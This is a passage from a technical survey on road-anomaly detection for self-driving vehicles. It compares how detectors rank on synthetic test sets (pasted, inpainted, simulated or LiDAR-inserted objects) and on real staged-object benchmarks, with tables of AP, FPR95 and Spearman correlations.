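Yan and Elger give no RoadAnomaly21 or RoadObstacle21 results for RbA and Mask2Anomaly. The RbA values in those columns come from *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024), and the Mask2Anomaly values come from Liu and colleagues, who created ClimaOoD. Their AP values on L&F for the same detectors are within 0.1 points of Yan and Elger's. The false alarm rates differ more. For RbA with outliers on L&F, de Jorge and colleagues report an FPR95 of 8.7%, compared with Yan and Elger's 6.3%.

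Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two tests agree on the order of n detectors:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the 12 detectors with results on all four sets, the AP values above give:

| Pair of test sets | Type of comparison | ρ |
|---|---|---|
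| Static and L&F | Synthetic and real | 0.72 |
| Static and RoadAnomaly21 | Synthetic and real | 0.35 |
| Static and RoadObstacle21 | Synthetic and real | 0.33 |
| L&F and RoadAnomaly21 | Both real | 0.43 |
| L&F and RoadObstacle21 | Both real | 0.69 |
| RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 | Both real | 0.61 |

The ranking of detectors on Static, the pasted set, predicts their ranking on L&F about as well as any real set predicts the ranking on another. Static does worse at predicting the rankings on the other two real sets, but L&F, which consists of real photographs, is not much better at predicting the ranking on RoadAnomaly21. Static and L&F both show German streets through similar cameras, which may affect the ranking more than whether the objects are pasted. With 12 detectors, the standard error of each ρ is roughly 0.3, which is too large to establish that rankings differ more between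 synthetic and real sets than among real sets.

Rankings are most consistent across the four test sets at the top and bottom. RPL is among the top five on all four, while maximum softmax and SML are always among the bottom three. Some other methods change rank sharply. PEBAL is third on Static but last on RoadObstacle21, and Maskomaly is tenth on Static but second on RoadAnomaly21.

Results for the same detector also vary between papers. For Mask2Anomaly on L&F, Yan and Elger list an AP of 69.4, de Jorge and colleagues 64.5, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) 46.0. These differences could come from separate training runs or different versions of the detector. The validation sets are also small, with only 10 images in RoadAnomaly21's. A lead of two or three points in the table is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

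### Outlier-trained detectors do better on pasted objects

The false alarm rates in the table show a clearer pattern than the ranks, and they can be compared more directly between Static and L&F than AP can. All six detectors with outlier training have a higher false alarm rate on the real objects than on the pasted ones, and Mask2Anomaly's is more than eleven times as high. Of the seven without outlier training, three have a higher rate on the real objects and four have a lower one.

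RbA appears in both groups. Without outlier training, its false alarm rate is 17.7% on the pasted objects and 10.6% on the real ones, so the real test is easier for this network. Outlier training cuts the rate to a fifth of its original value on the pasted objects but only to about three fifths on the real ones, which makes the real test the harder one.

Yan and Elger think outlier-trained detectors succeed on Static because it is synthetic. The earlier argument about pasted training and test objects predicts this pattern, but other explanations also fit. One is that COCO's object categories overlap with Static's. Object placement also differs, since objects lie on the road in L&F but can be almost anywhere in Static. Placement probably explains why Yan and Elger's road filter, which involves no outlier training, raised AP by 50 points over Maskomaly on L&F but by only 12 on Static.

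De Jorge and colleagues ran an experiment that separates some of these explanations. They trained three detectors with pasted COCO objects, and again with the same categories inpainted by Stable Diffusion. The table gives FPR95.

| Detector | Training outliers | Static | L&F | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | None | 7.4 | 13.9 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Pasted | 2.2 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
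| Mask2Anomaly | Inpainted | 2.1 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| RPL | None | 38.5 | 66.3 | 39.6 | 3.2 |
| RPL | Pasted | 1.2 | 3.2 | 18.1 | 0.3 |
| RPL | Inpainted | 0.5 | 1.6 | 46.8 | 0.9 |
| RbA | None | 17.7 | 10.6 | 86.4 | 0.2 |
| RbA | Pasted | 4.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 0.04 |
| RbA | Inpainted | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0.04 |

Training on pasted objects reduced false alarms by a larger factor on Static than on L&F for all three detectors. Mask2Anomaly's false-alarm rate fell by more than two thirds on Static and barely changed on L&F. So far, this fits the idea that the detectors had learned to find pasted objects.

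But all three detectors had slightly lower false alarm rates on Static after training with inpainted objects instead of pasted ones. If they had mainly learned to find pasted edges, the change should have made them worse. De Jorge and colleagues also trained the detectors on 25 other kinds of inpainted object, chosen as things one might find on a street, and got false alarm rates on Static between 0.7% and 3.4%, about as low as with pasted COCO objects. So neither the pasting nor the exact categories can explain most of the good results on Static. Pasted and inpainted objects may still share some cue, such as texture that differs from the camera's, or the objects in Static may be large and easy to tell from a street.

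The advantage on pasted objects also appears only in the comparison with L&F. On RoadObstacle21, another set of staged objects, training with pasted outliers cut Mask2Anomaly's false alarm rate from 6.9% to 0.4%, a larger reduction than on Static.

### The same objects in different streets

Appearance shift can also lower a detector's score on real objects. To measure this effect on its own, de Jorge and colleagues made three synthetic test sets with their inpainting method, POC ("placing objects in context"). They put the same 25 types of object, such as wild animals and rubbish bags, into Cityscapes images, Indian street scenes, and images from ACDC, which was recorded in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

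The POC method uses a text-driven segmentation model to find the road, then picks a random patch of it. Stable Diffusion paints the object there, and the segmentation model outlines it. If the segmentation model cannot find the object, the program discards the image. Otherwise, it restores the original pixels everywhere except the object and a soft border around it. When people compared images made with this guided placement and with random placement, they preferred the guided version 43% of the time and the random one 18%, and had no clear preference in the rest. Discarding objects that the segmentation model cannot find probably makes the test easier, since objects that one network misses are often hard for another.

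After training with pasted outliers, Mask2Anomaly had an AP of 93.9 on the Cityscapes images, 85.5 on the Indian scenes and 72.8 on ACDC. RPL's AP on the same three sets was 88.4, 78.7 and 65.4. Both detectors' false alarm rates rose, Mask2Anomaly's from 0.5% to 6.2%. A change of scene can therefore lower AP by more than 20 points, even with the same types of object and the same insertion method. De Jorge and colleagues found that unknown pixels had very high anomaly scores in every dataset, while the scores of known pixels rose in unfamiliar-looking scenes. They conclude that tests with a strong appearance shift underestimate a detector's performance, because vehicles will operate in areas that their training data represent well.

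That assumption is optimistic for weather, but the measurement matters for any estimate of the realism gap because RoadAnomaly21 differs from Cityscapes in both its objects and its scenes. If a detector scores 20 points lower on RoadAnomaly21 than on objects inserted into Cityscapes, the difference in scenes alone could explain the drop.

De Jorge and colleagues also added familiar objects, such as cars and people, to the POC sets, so a detector that flagged every generated object would lose precision. After outlier training, Mask2Anomaly and RPL reached AP values of 88 to 96 on the Cityscapes version. Unless the familiar objects were few, these detectors can't have flagged many of them. This extends the evidence from Loiseau and colleagues' generated cars to detectors with outlier training, though less directly, because the evidence here is an overall score.

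### Staged and simulated video

SOS, the set of staged videos, and CARLA-WildLife, its simulated counterpart, are the closest to a matched pair. Maag and colleagues tested one outlier-trained detector, maximised entropy, on both.

The results on real and simulated videos were close. AP was 85.6 on the real videos and 79.5 on the simulated ones, and FPR95 was 1.3% and 1.4%, respectively. The system lost track of 3 of 26 real objects (12%) and 8 of 62 simulated ones (13%) for more than 80% of their frames. The simulated test was, if anything, slightly harder, but the detector had never trained on simulated streets.

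This evidence is encouraging but thin. Only one detector was tested, so there is no ranking to compare. The object types also differ, so an easier set of objects could have cancelled the effect of unfamiliar rendering. Maag and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, and the best value was 0.72 for the real videos and 0.81 for the simulated ones. An engineer who chose 0.81 from the simulation would flag fewer pixels on the road than with 0.72, and AP and FPR95 do not reveal this error.

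### A generated test that puts RbA last

Liu and colleagues tested four detectors on the 1,200 images of ClimaOoD, in which both the street and the object are generated. They used the detectors as originally published, without training them on ClimaOoD. The detector UNO has an additional class for unknown objects. The table compares average AP on ClimaOoD with AP on four real sets, including RoadAnomaly, the older collection of web photographs.

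| Detector | ClimaOoD | L&F | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 80.5 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| RPL | 77.3 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 59.0 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| RbA | 51.0 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 98.4 |

RbA is first on three of the four real sets but last on ClimaOoD, nearly 30 points behind UNO, so a team relying on ClimaOoD would have rejected it. ClimaOoD combines six kinds of scene with clear or bad weather, and the four detectors ranked in the same order in all 12 combinations, so RbA's low rank was not the result of one odd scene.

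Four detectors are too few for a general conclusion, and their ranking differs between the real sets. But the pattern for RbA recurs elsewhere. The outlier-trained RbA is 20 points behind Mask2Anomaly on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static but slightly ahead on L&F. On WayPOP, it drew level with Mask2Anomaly and then overtook it as the insertion became more realistic. One possible reason is RbA's much shorter training on inserted objects. RoadAnomaly21 is an exception, with Mask2Anomaly ahead.

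Liu and colleagues report a high correlation with RoadAnomaly21, 0.86 for entropy and 0.87 for the largest logit, but do not state how many models it covers. The two correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.79 without the rule that makes distant objects smaller, and to 0.72 and 0.74 with an older version of Stable Diffusion. Both drops suggest that more realistic images match real ones better, as Loiseau and colleagues also found when they selected images by hand. A correlation in confidence alone is not enough to validate a synthetic test, because the ranking in the table is reversed despite these high correlations.

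### Training on synthetic objects

Training on synthetic objects can improve a detector's performance on real ones, even when the synthetic objects would make a poor test. Loiseau and colleagues trained two sizes of RbA on their generated images and tested them on RoadAnomaly21. The smaller version's AP was 78.4 without outliers in training, 84.9 with the 656 generated images selected for realism, 84.8 with all the generated images, and 85.3 with pasted COCO objects. The larger version's AP was 79.6, 88.0, 88.6 and 88.7, in the same order. Selecting realistic images made no clear difference, and they infer that training needs less realism than testing.

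This is plausible because training and testing use the objects differently. A training object only has to help the network learn a useful boundary between known and unknown, and a strange-looking sofa can do that. In a test, anything odd about an object that makes it easier or harder to find changes the score.

More realistic outliers improved detection in some of de Jorge and colleagues' experiments. On L&F, replacing pasted outliers with inpainted ones raised AP from 64.5 to 73.0 for Mask2Anomaly, from 58.4 to 69.2 for RPL and from 70.9 to 78.9 for RbA. On RoadAnomaly21, which Loiseau and colleagues used, the same change lowered AP for all three methods, by ten points for RPL. More realistic outliers therefore helped where the real scenes resembled the training scenes but not with photographs from elsewhere, so the two studies are consistent.

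A synthetic test can also mislead someone choosing training data. When RPL was trained with inpainted outliers instead of pasted ones, its AP on the POC objects in Cityscapes images improved from 88.4 to 94.3, but its false alarm rate on RoadAnomaly21 rose from 18.1% to 46.8%.

Training on ClimaOoD produced mostly small gains. Across four detectors and four real test sets, AP and FPR95 each improved in 14 of 16 cases. The average AP gain across all 16 is 2.9 points, although Liu and colleagues give 3.25 in their summary. RPL gained 7.3 points on RoadAnomaly, while RbA lost half a point on RoadObstacle21. Liu and colleagues attribute the mixed results on RoadObstacle21 to its small objects, which their generated data do not match. They report no repeated training runs, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

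Correct labels may matter more than the number of synthetic objects. In the object detection experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, using a quarter of the images with generated outliers gave an AP of 46.4 on real road obstacles, compared with 48.7 for the full set. The generator was also supposed to replace some cars with unusual objects, but in 1,307 cases it painted another car, which made the label wrong. Restoring the original cars raised the detector's AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7. In a test set, the same fault would cause a correctly recognised car to be counted as a missed unknown object, which is a good reason to have people check generated test images one by one.

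## Do LiDAR results on synthetic unknowns predict results on real ones?

Mosco and colleagues tested nine LiDAR detectors both on real objects in the road and on furniture and household goods that they inserted into existing scans. The detectors ranked almost the same in both tests when they had trained on the same dataset for each and the inserted objects stood on the road. The rankings were less alike when the inserted objects also stood on pavements, and much less alike when the scans came from a coarser sensor. Before this comparison, researchers had disagreed for several years about whether inserted objects belong in LiDAR tests.

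### What insertion has to get right

A typical automotive LiDAR rotates while sending out pulses along a fixed set of beams, each at its own vertical angle. Each returning pulse gives the distance to a surface, which locates a point in 3D, and the strength of the return, called intensity. The points from one rotation form a scan, also called a point cloud. The sensors in the main driving datasets have 32 to 128 beams.

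An inserted object has to fit the scan in four respects. Its points must lie in rows, one for each beam that hits the object, whereas points sampled from a 3D model cover the surface evenly. The object must also block the beams, since a real object leaves a "shadow" without points behind it and shows only the side that faces the sensor. Its intensity must suit the material, the angle of the surface and the distance. And its points must thin out with distance. An upright surface of width w and height h at distance d receives roughly

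N = wh / (d² Δφ Δθ)

points, where Δφ and Δθ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring pulses, in radians. With assumed spacings of 0.2° and 0.4°, a box half a metre wide and high gets about 103 points at 10 m but only six at 40 m. If a team recorded the box at 10 m and simply moved it to 40 m, it would be far too dense.

Shape matters more in LiDAR scans than in photographs because the scans have no colour. In *3DOS*, Alliegro, Cappio Borlino and Tommasi (2022) studied novelty detection on point clouds of single objects and noted that a dishwasher and a microwave are hard to tell apart without scale, colour and surroundings. Driving scans keep the scale and surroundings. Alliegro and colleagues also tested clean 3D models and scans of physical objects separately, because the scans have noise, uneven density and missing parts.

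### Objects added without shadows

Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, inserted objects by adding their points to scans from KITTI. They kept each object at its original distance from the sensor, which preserves its point density, and placed it in a random direction. They adjusted the intensity to the range found in KITTI but did not remove the points behind the object, which a real object would have blocked. They argued that this was acceptable because the object detector had already trained on scans with objects inserted in a similar way. This argument has some force, because the training scans also kept the points behind inserted ordinary cars and pedestrians.

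The team inserted an object only where the detector mistook it for a car, pedestrian or cyclist with a confidence above 0.3. The test therefore measures whether a method can recognise these misidentifications. It does not cover objects that the detector misses, which a car could also hit.

Some of the objects came from the CARLA simulator and others from real scans. The real ones were objects that the KITTI benchmark ignores, roadside objects (such as bike racks and potted plants) that a detector had mistaken for pedestrians, and unusual vehicles from Waymo recordings. The table gives the AUROC for each source. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an object's internal features are from those of the known classes, a one-class SVM draws a boundary around the known features, and normalizing flows fit a probability model to them. The three dropout measures come from repeated runs with random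 dropout.

| Method | CARLA | KITTI, ignored | KITTI, mistaken for pedestrians | Waymo vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 96.0 | 95.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Normalizing flows | 93.6 | 85.8 | 91.7 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.3 | 86.3 | 72.5 | 88.3 |
| Dropout: entropy of the average output | 85.3 | 78.7 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
| Dropout: average entropy | 85.3 | 78.2 | 86.8 | 80.0 |
| One-class SVM | 66.5 | 67.0 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
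| Dropout: disagreement between runs | 45.0 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 67.5 |

For these seven methods, the rank correlation between the simulated objects and the three real sources is 0.96, 0.57 and 0.82. Between pairs of real sources it is 0.43, 0.54 and 0.86. The simulated objects therefore predicted the methods' ranking on each real source about as well as the real sources predicted one another's. They predicted the scores themselves less well, since maximum softmax scored 13 points lower on two of the real sources than on CARLA. All four groups lacked shadows, however, so the comparison shows the effect of simulating the object but not the effect of inserting it.

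### Rare classes in unmodified scans

Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, objected that missing shadows and odd intensities give a detector clues it would not have on the road, so they built a test from unmodified nuScenes scans. Its unknown objects belong to rare classes that nuScenes labels but leaves out of its usual detection benchmark, such as animals, debris, strollers and police vehicles. The team left out every training scene that contained one of these objects, so that they would be new to the detector. This reduced the training data by about 35%, but the detector's mean AP on known classes fell only from 55.6 to 54.1.

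The test has real shadows and intensities, but only the narrow range of objects typical of held-out classes. Of its 4,513 unknown objects, 3,332 are things that people push or pull. The test also counts only objects for which the detector produced a box close to the true position, so objects it missed entirely don't affect the score.

Normalizing flows had the highest overall AUROC in the test by Huang and colleagues (90.3) but came last in this one (67.0). Maximum softmax barely changed, from 90.0 to 88.9. Normalizing flows may have relied on the marks of insertion, especially since better blending had hurt a similar method, embedding density, on Fishyscapes Web. But the two LiDAR tests also used different object detectors, sensors, cities and types of object, and the AUROC of normalizing flows varied widely over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points. The reversal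 is therefore a reason to be suspicious of inserted objects, but not enough for a firm conclusion.

Kösel and colleagues used synthetic objects for training. They stretched or shrank known objects by unusual amounts, separately along each axis, so that a truck might become very short and wide. A small network then learned to distinguish the features of these distorted objects from those of ordinary ones. On unmodified scans, it reached an AP of 24.7 for unknown objects, compared with 13.7 for maximum softmax, although the two methods had almost equal AUROC values. The team acknowledges that the distorted objects are unlike real LiDAR data, but this affects only the training.

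### Real objects in front of a LiDAR

Real LiDAR recordings of road hazards were scarce before STU. An earlier set of staged obstacles, SOD, used a sensor with only 16 beams, and two more datasets, TOR4D and Rare4D, are not public. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings made with a 128-beam sensor and eight cameras. Of its 70 sequences with unknown objects, 68 are staged, and two show objects the team came across in traffic. For the staged sequences, one person placed objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards on a quiet road, two watched for traffic, and a fourth drove past at no more than 50 km/h. If another vehicle approached, they stopped recording and removed the object.

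The team checked the labels of two existing driving datasets and chose objects that do not appear in them. It excluded objects such as parking meters and utility boxes from the scoring because they appear unlabeled in the training data of models trained on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with labels for individual LiDAR points. The team's own labels extend to 150 m, but the scores cover only the nearest 50 m, the limit of SemanticKITTI's labels.

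Most of the unknown objects in STU are less than a metre tall, and a typical one averages fewer than 50 points. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports 87,499 unknown points among the 193.9 million scored points in STU's 1,960 validation scans. That is about 45 points per scan, or 0.045% of the scored points, so random scores would have an AP of 0.045%.

Nekrasov and colleagues adapted several camera methods to Mask4Former3D, a region-based network for LiDAR. Their best method, an ensemble of three networks, had an AP of 6.9 on the validation scans.

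### Insertion that follows the beams

Mosco and colleagues returned to inserted objects after STU appeared. They considered STU's scenes simple, with few unknown objects, and its 128-beam scans too different from the usual training data. They inserted 29 types of object from ModelNet, a collection of 3D models, into validation scans from nuScenes (32 beams), SemanticPOSS (40) and SemanticKITTI (64). The types include bathtubs, sofas, pianos and bottles. Their procedure handles all four of the properties that earlier insertion had found difficult:

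1. A program samples points densely from the surface of the model, rotates and shrinks the object at random, and places it on a flat surface within 50 m of the sensor.
2. It projects the whole scan, including the object, onto a grid called a range image. Each row of the grid corresponds to one beam, and each of its 2,048 columns to a horizontal direction.
3. Where several points fall into the same cell, it keeps only the nearest one. This removes the road behind the object, the far side of the object, and any part of it that a real car or post would hide. The remaining points lie in rows and thin out with distance.
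4. It computes an intensity for each point of the object.

The intensity comes from a simple model of light on a matt surface:

i = ρ · max(0, −⟨**n**, **r**⟩) / d²

Here ρ is the reflectivity of the material, **n** is the direction the surface faces, **r** is the direction of the beam, and d is the distance. The product in angle brackets is −1 when the beam hits the surface head-on and 0 when it only grazes it. Mosco and colleagues assigned a reflectivity of 0.60 to ceramic, 0.40 to wood and 0.20 to a glass box. A ceramic sink facing the sensor at 10 m therefore has an intensity of 0.60/100 = 0.006. Turning the surface by 60° halves the intensity to 0.003, and moving the sink to 20 m instead reduces it to 0.0015. The program then scales these values to the average intensity of the scan and adds a little noise.

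This is much closer to a real measurement than adding points without shadows, but it is still a model. It gives each type of object one reflectivity, although a real office chair may combine cloth, plastic and chrome. Some sensors already correct their readings for distance, and for those, dividing by d² makes distant objects too dark. It is also uncertain how the sensor would have responded to the objects in WayPOP, which edits LiDAR distances. Mosco and colleagues also report no control with inserted familiar objects, such as cars.

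Each of the three datasets has two versions, or splits. In the single-object split, about 40% of the scans contain one object, which stands on the road (or, in SemanticPOSS, on any ground). In the multi-object split, about 60% of the scans contain one to four objects, which may also stand on pavements or, in some of the datasets, in parking areas.

### The same detectors on inserted and real objects

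SemanticKITTI-OoD, the version based on SemanticKITTI, is the closest match to STU because the detectors in both tests learned their known classes from SemanticKITTI. The match is not exact because the STU team also trained its detectors on some STU scans without unknown objects, while LIDO, Mosco and colleagues' detector, was not trained on those scans.

LIDO does not train on unknown objects, real or synthetic. It computes an average feature vector, or prototype, for each known class. Its anomaly score averages two parts. The first is high when a point's features are far from every prototype and its class probabilities are spread out. The second depends on the length of another feature vector. Training makes this vector long for known classes, so a short one suggests an unknown object.

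The table compares LIDO with three methods built on Mask4Former3D, using STU's validation scans.

| Detector | STU: AP | Single: AP | Multi: AP | STU: AUROC | Single: AUROC | Multi: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 27.5 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 89.9 |
| Ensemble | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12.0 | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| Maximum logit | 2.0 | 4.8 | 13.8 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| RbA | 1.6 | 4.6 | 13.6 | 73.0 | 59.7 | 71.4 |

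The four detectors rank in the same order by AP on the single-object split as on STU. On the multi-object split, the order nearly reverses and LIDO comes last. The AUROC order changes much less, with only LIDO and the ensemble trading places on the multi-object split. Results on STU's hidden test set support the AP order on its validation scans, with AP values of 15.0 for LIDO, 5.2 for the ensemble, 0.95 for maximum logit and 0.81 for RbA.

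Mosco and colleagues also combined five scoring methods with MinkowskiNet, the network that LIDO uses, so nine detectors have results on STU and on all the synthetic sets. The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the detectors' ranking on each synthetic set and their ranking on the STU validation set.

| Synthetic set | Beams | Inserted objects | ρ with STU, by AP | ρ with STU, by AUROC |
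|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI-OoD, single | 64 | 1,634 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| SemanticKITTI-OoD, multi | 64 | 4,894 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| SemanticPOSS-OoD, single | 40 | 196 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| SemanticPOSS-OoD, multi | 40 | 586 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| nuScenes-OoD, single | 32 | 2,398 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| nuScenes-OoD, multi | 32 | 7,268 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.98 is higher than any between two camera test sets in the earlier comparison of 12 detectors, including pairs of real test sets. But it may overstate how well synthetic results predict real ones, because the nine detectors use only two network architectures and several share a scoring method. The detectors also range from useless to fairly good, which makes them easy to rank. Still, the detector that did best on the single-object split of SemanticKITTI-OoD was also the best of the nine on STU.

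### Why the order changed

AP depends heavily on the points with the highest scores. On the multi-object split, the threshold at which maximum logit catches 95% of unknown points also flags 99.3% of known points, so the remaining 5% of unknown points score below almost all the known ones. Maximum logit still has the highest AP of the four methods because it ranks some other unknown points near the top. A hypothetical detector that gives its highest scores to one in seven unknown points and ranks the rest at random would have an AP of about 14 and an AUROC of only 57.

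Mosco and colleagues suggest that AP may be higher on their multi-object splits because these contain more unknown points. SemanticKITTI-OoD's multi-object split has three times as many objects as its other split, and the AP of maximum logit and RbA roughly tripled too. But more unknown points alone would raise every detector's AP, and LIDO's fell. LIDO's AUROC, which does not depend on the share of unknown points, also fell, while AUROC rose by 8 points for maximum logit and 12 for RbA. The likely cause is the placement of the objects. Objects on pavements and in parking areas seem to be harder for LIDO than objects on the road, and easier for the other two detectors.

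Differences in the share of unknown points can also distort the comparison with STU. One of the MinkowskiNet detectors ranks points about as well as chance on SemanticKITTI-OoD, so its AP should be close to the share of unknown points there. Its AP is 0.22 on the single-object split and 0.53 on the other, which suggests shares of very roughly 0.2% and 0.5%, several times STU's 0.045%. The larger shares probably explain some of the increase in AP for maximum logit and RbA on the inserted objects. They should also have raised LIDO's AP, so its drop from 27.5 on STU to 10.6 on the single-object split is more striking.

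The difference between synthetic and real scores varied across the four detectors, so a team could not have predicted a detector's score on STU by adjusting its synthetic score by a fixed amount. AUROC was lower on the synthetic single-object split than on STU by 11 points for maximum logit and 13 points for RbA, but the two scores were within about two points of each other for LIDO and the ensemble. AP was higher on the synthetic split for maximum logit and RbA, and much lower for LIDO.

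STU's 128-beam sensor places more points on a small object than SemanticKITTI's 64-beam sensor does, which should make the object easier to detect. But a network trained on 64-beam scans has to interpret denser scans than those it was trained on. Nekrasov and colleagues considered the difference between their urban scenes and SemanticKITTI minimal, especially close to the car, but the results of Mosco and colleagues suggest otherwise. In those results, a standard network's mean overlap with the true regions of known classes was 65.0% on the single-object split and 36.8% on STU, though the classes scored were not exactly the same.

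Results on nuScenes-OoD, which has the coarsest scans, agree poorly with those on STU, but this may have little to do with insertion. Mosco and colleagues trained new versions of the detectors on nuScenes for this test, and LIDO ranked low partly because it learned the known classes badly from the sparse data. Its mean overlap on those classes was 12 points below a standard network's, compared with less than four points below on SemanticKITTI-OoD.

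Distance also has a very large effect. On STU, LIDO's AP is 40.8 for points within 10 m and 44.1 between 10 and 20 m, but it drops to 5.5 between 20 and 30 m and to 0.2 between 30 and 40 m. Unknown points may be rarer farther away, which would explain some of the drop. Still, a synthetic set with most objects within 20 m could give a very different score from one with objects spread evenly over 50 m, even if every inserted point were perfect.

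### Training on raised patches of road

Training on synthetic objects has produced the largest improvement on STU so far. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AP of 61.3 on the hidden test set and 74.2 on the validation scans. The paper describes the test result as more than ten times the previous best, comparing it with the 5.2 of the STU team's ensemble, but it is about four times LIDO's 15.0.

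The synthetic objects are bumps in the road. For each bump, a program picks a patch of road with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 m and covers it with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. It raises the 30% of points with the highest noise values by up to 40 cm, keeps the largest connected group and labels it unknown. The procedure needs no 3D models, but the bumps cast no shadows and keep the road's LiDAR intensity.

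Li and colleagues also used "void" points, which in LiDAR data come mostly from a few kinds of object, such as rubbish bins and lamps. They gave these points a softer label than they gave the bumps, because the objects are repetitive and some are not really anomalies.

Their network has K outputs for the known classes and another K for unknown objects. The basic anomaly score is

S = log( Σ over all 2K outputs of exp(z) / Σ over the K known outputs of exp(z) )

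S is close to 0 when the known outputs dominate and is log 2, about 0.69, when the two groups contribute equally. The network then multiplies S by a learned weight of at least 1, which depends on how the outputs for a point compare with patterns the network has learned for each class. Li and colleagues call this part the Neural Distribution Prior. It is meant to correct for road and vegetation supplying far more training points than classes such as bicycles.

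The team removed parts of the method in turn to measure their effect on the validation scans:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Void points only | 2.1 | 22.5 |
| Void points and bumps, both with full labels | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Bumps only | 67.1 | 1.9 |
| Void points and bumps, without the learned weight | 58.7 | 3.0 |
| Full method | 74.2 | 1.4 |

The crude synthetic bumps were much better training examples than real objects, plausibly because they are varied, with a different shape for every bump. Traces left by inserting objects into scans cannot explain the score, because STU's objects are real. The bumps, like the stretched trucks of Kösel and colleagues, fit the view of Loiseau and colleagues that training needs less realism than testing.

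The choice of score also made a large difference. With the same training objects, a version based on entropy had a validation AP of only 27.9. Li and colleagues may also have benefited from starting with a model trained on SemanticKITTI and on Panoptic-CUDAL, a dataset whose sensor arrangement the STU team copied. LIDO had never trained on scans from that arrangement, so we cannot credit the whole difference between 15.0 and 61.3 to the bumps and the learned weight.

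Li and colleagues also tested their method on held-out classes in SemanticKITTI, where its AP was 70.1. Maximum logit scored 53.9 there and RbA 55.2, compared with 2.0 and 1.6 on STU. AP on a test made entirely of real objects can therefore be further from AP on STU than AP on a synthetic test is, although the held-out classes are the closer match by AUROC. The void points used to train Li and colleagues' method may also have included these classes, in which case its 70.1 would be weak evidence of how it performs on new objects.

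Other recent methods score much lower on STU. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an earlier paper by most of the same researchers, also trains on synthetic outliers. Its validation AP is about 10.7 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Zhang and colleagues' own method, ReinSeg, adds images from STU's eight cameras to a version of LIDO adapted to STU's scans. Adding the images raised AP from about 30.0 to 35.7, less than half of the 74.2 that Li and colleagues report.

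Even in the best of these results, the method of Li and colleagues matched only about a quarter of the unknown objects in the hidden test set with an overlap of more than half. The methods also raise many false alarms because known points far outnumber unknown ones. To catch 95% of the unknown points in the validation scans, or about 42 points per scan, LIDO flags about 34,000 known points per scan, ReinSeg about 10,500, and the method of Li and colleagues about 1,400.

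## How far can benchmarks of real objects be trusted?

The comparisons so far have used real test sets such as STU and Lost and Found as the standard for synthetic ones to match. This is fair only if scores on the real sets are good estimates of how a detector would perform in traffic. Recordings of real objects have no insertion artifacts, but people still chose the objects, the streets and the labels.

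### Objects that someone could carry onto a road

Nearly all of STU's objects had to be light enough for one person to place on the road and quickly remove, which rules out a fallen tree or a spilled load of gravel. Nekrasov and colleagues cite an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year between 2011 and 2014. But they chose objects based on their absence from the training data, not on what drivers actually hit.

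Safety also limits what the scenes show. The STU team stopped recording whenever another vehicle approached, so the staged sequences are unlikely to show traffic braking or swerving around the object. In RoadObstacle21, road surrounds every obstacle, so the dataset has no obstacle half hidden behind a parked car.

Reviewers disagree about how realistic STU is. Huang and colleagues credit it with a better balance of coverage and realism because it includes both staged objects and objects that the team came across by chance. Mosco and colleagues consider its scenes simple. Both can be right, because the sensor readings are real but the objects found by chance appear in only two sequences, which came from several hours of driving.

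### New objects or new scenery?

Web photographs show a wider range of places, but they differ from the training data in camera and scenery. Shoeb and colleagues' survey leaves out RoadAnomaly, the older collection of web photographs, partly because its viewpoints and camera heights can be unrealistic for a car. De Jorge and colleagues found that unfamiliar scenery can lower a detector's score even when the types of object stay the same.

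Results on two sets of staged obstacles suggest that the effect of scenery varies widely between detectors. Chan and colleagues tested 11 detectors on RoadObstacle21 and on a version of Lost and Found without known classes. RoadObstacle21 has varied road surfaces and weather, while the streets in Lost and Found resemble those of Cityscapes. Seven of the 11 detectors had a lower false alarm rate (FPR95) on RoadObstacle21. For maximum softmax, the rate fell from 33.2% on Lost and Found to 16.6% on RoadObstacle21, but for embedding density it rose from 10.4% to 46.4%. The objects also differ between the two sets, so the scenery may not explain the whole change.

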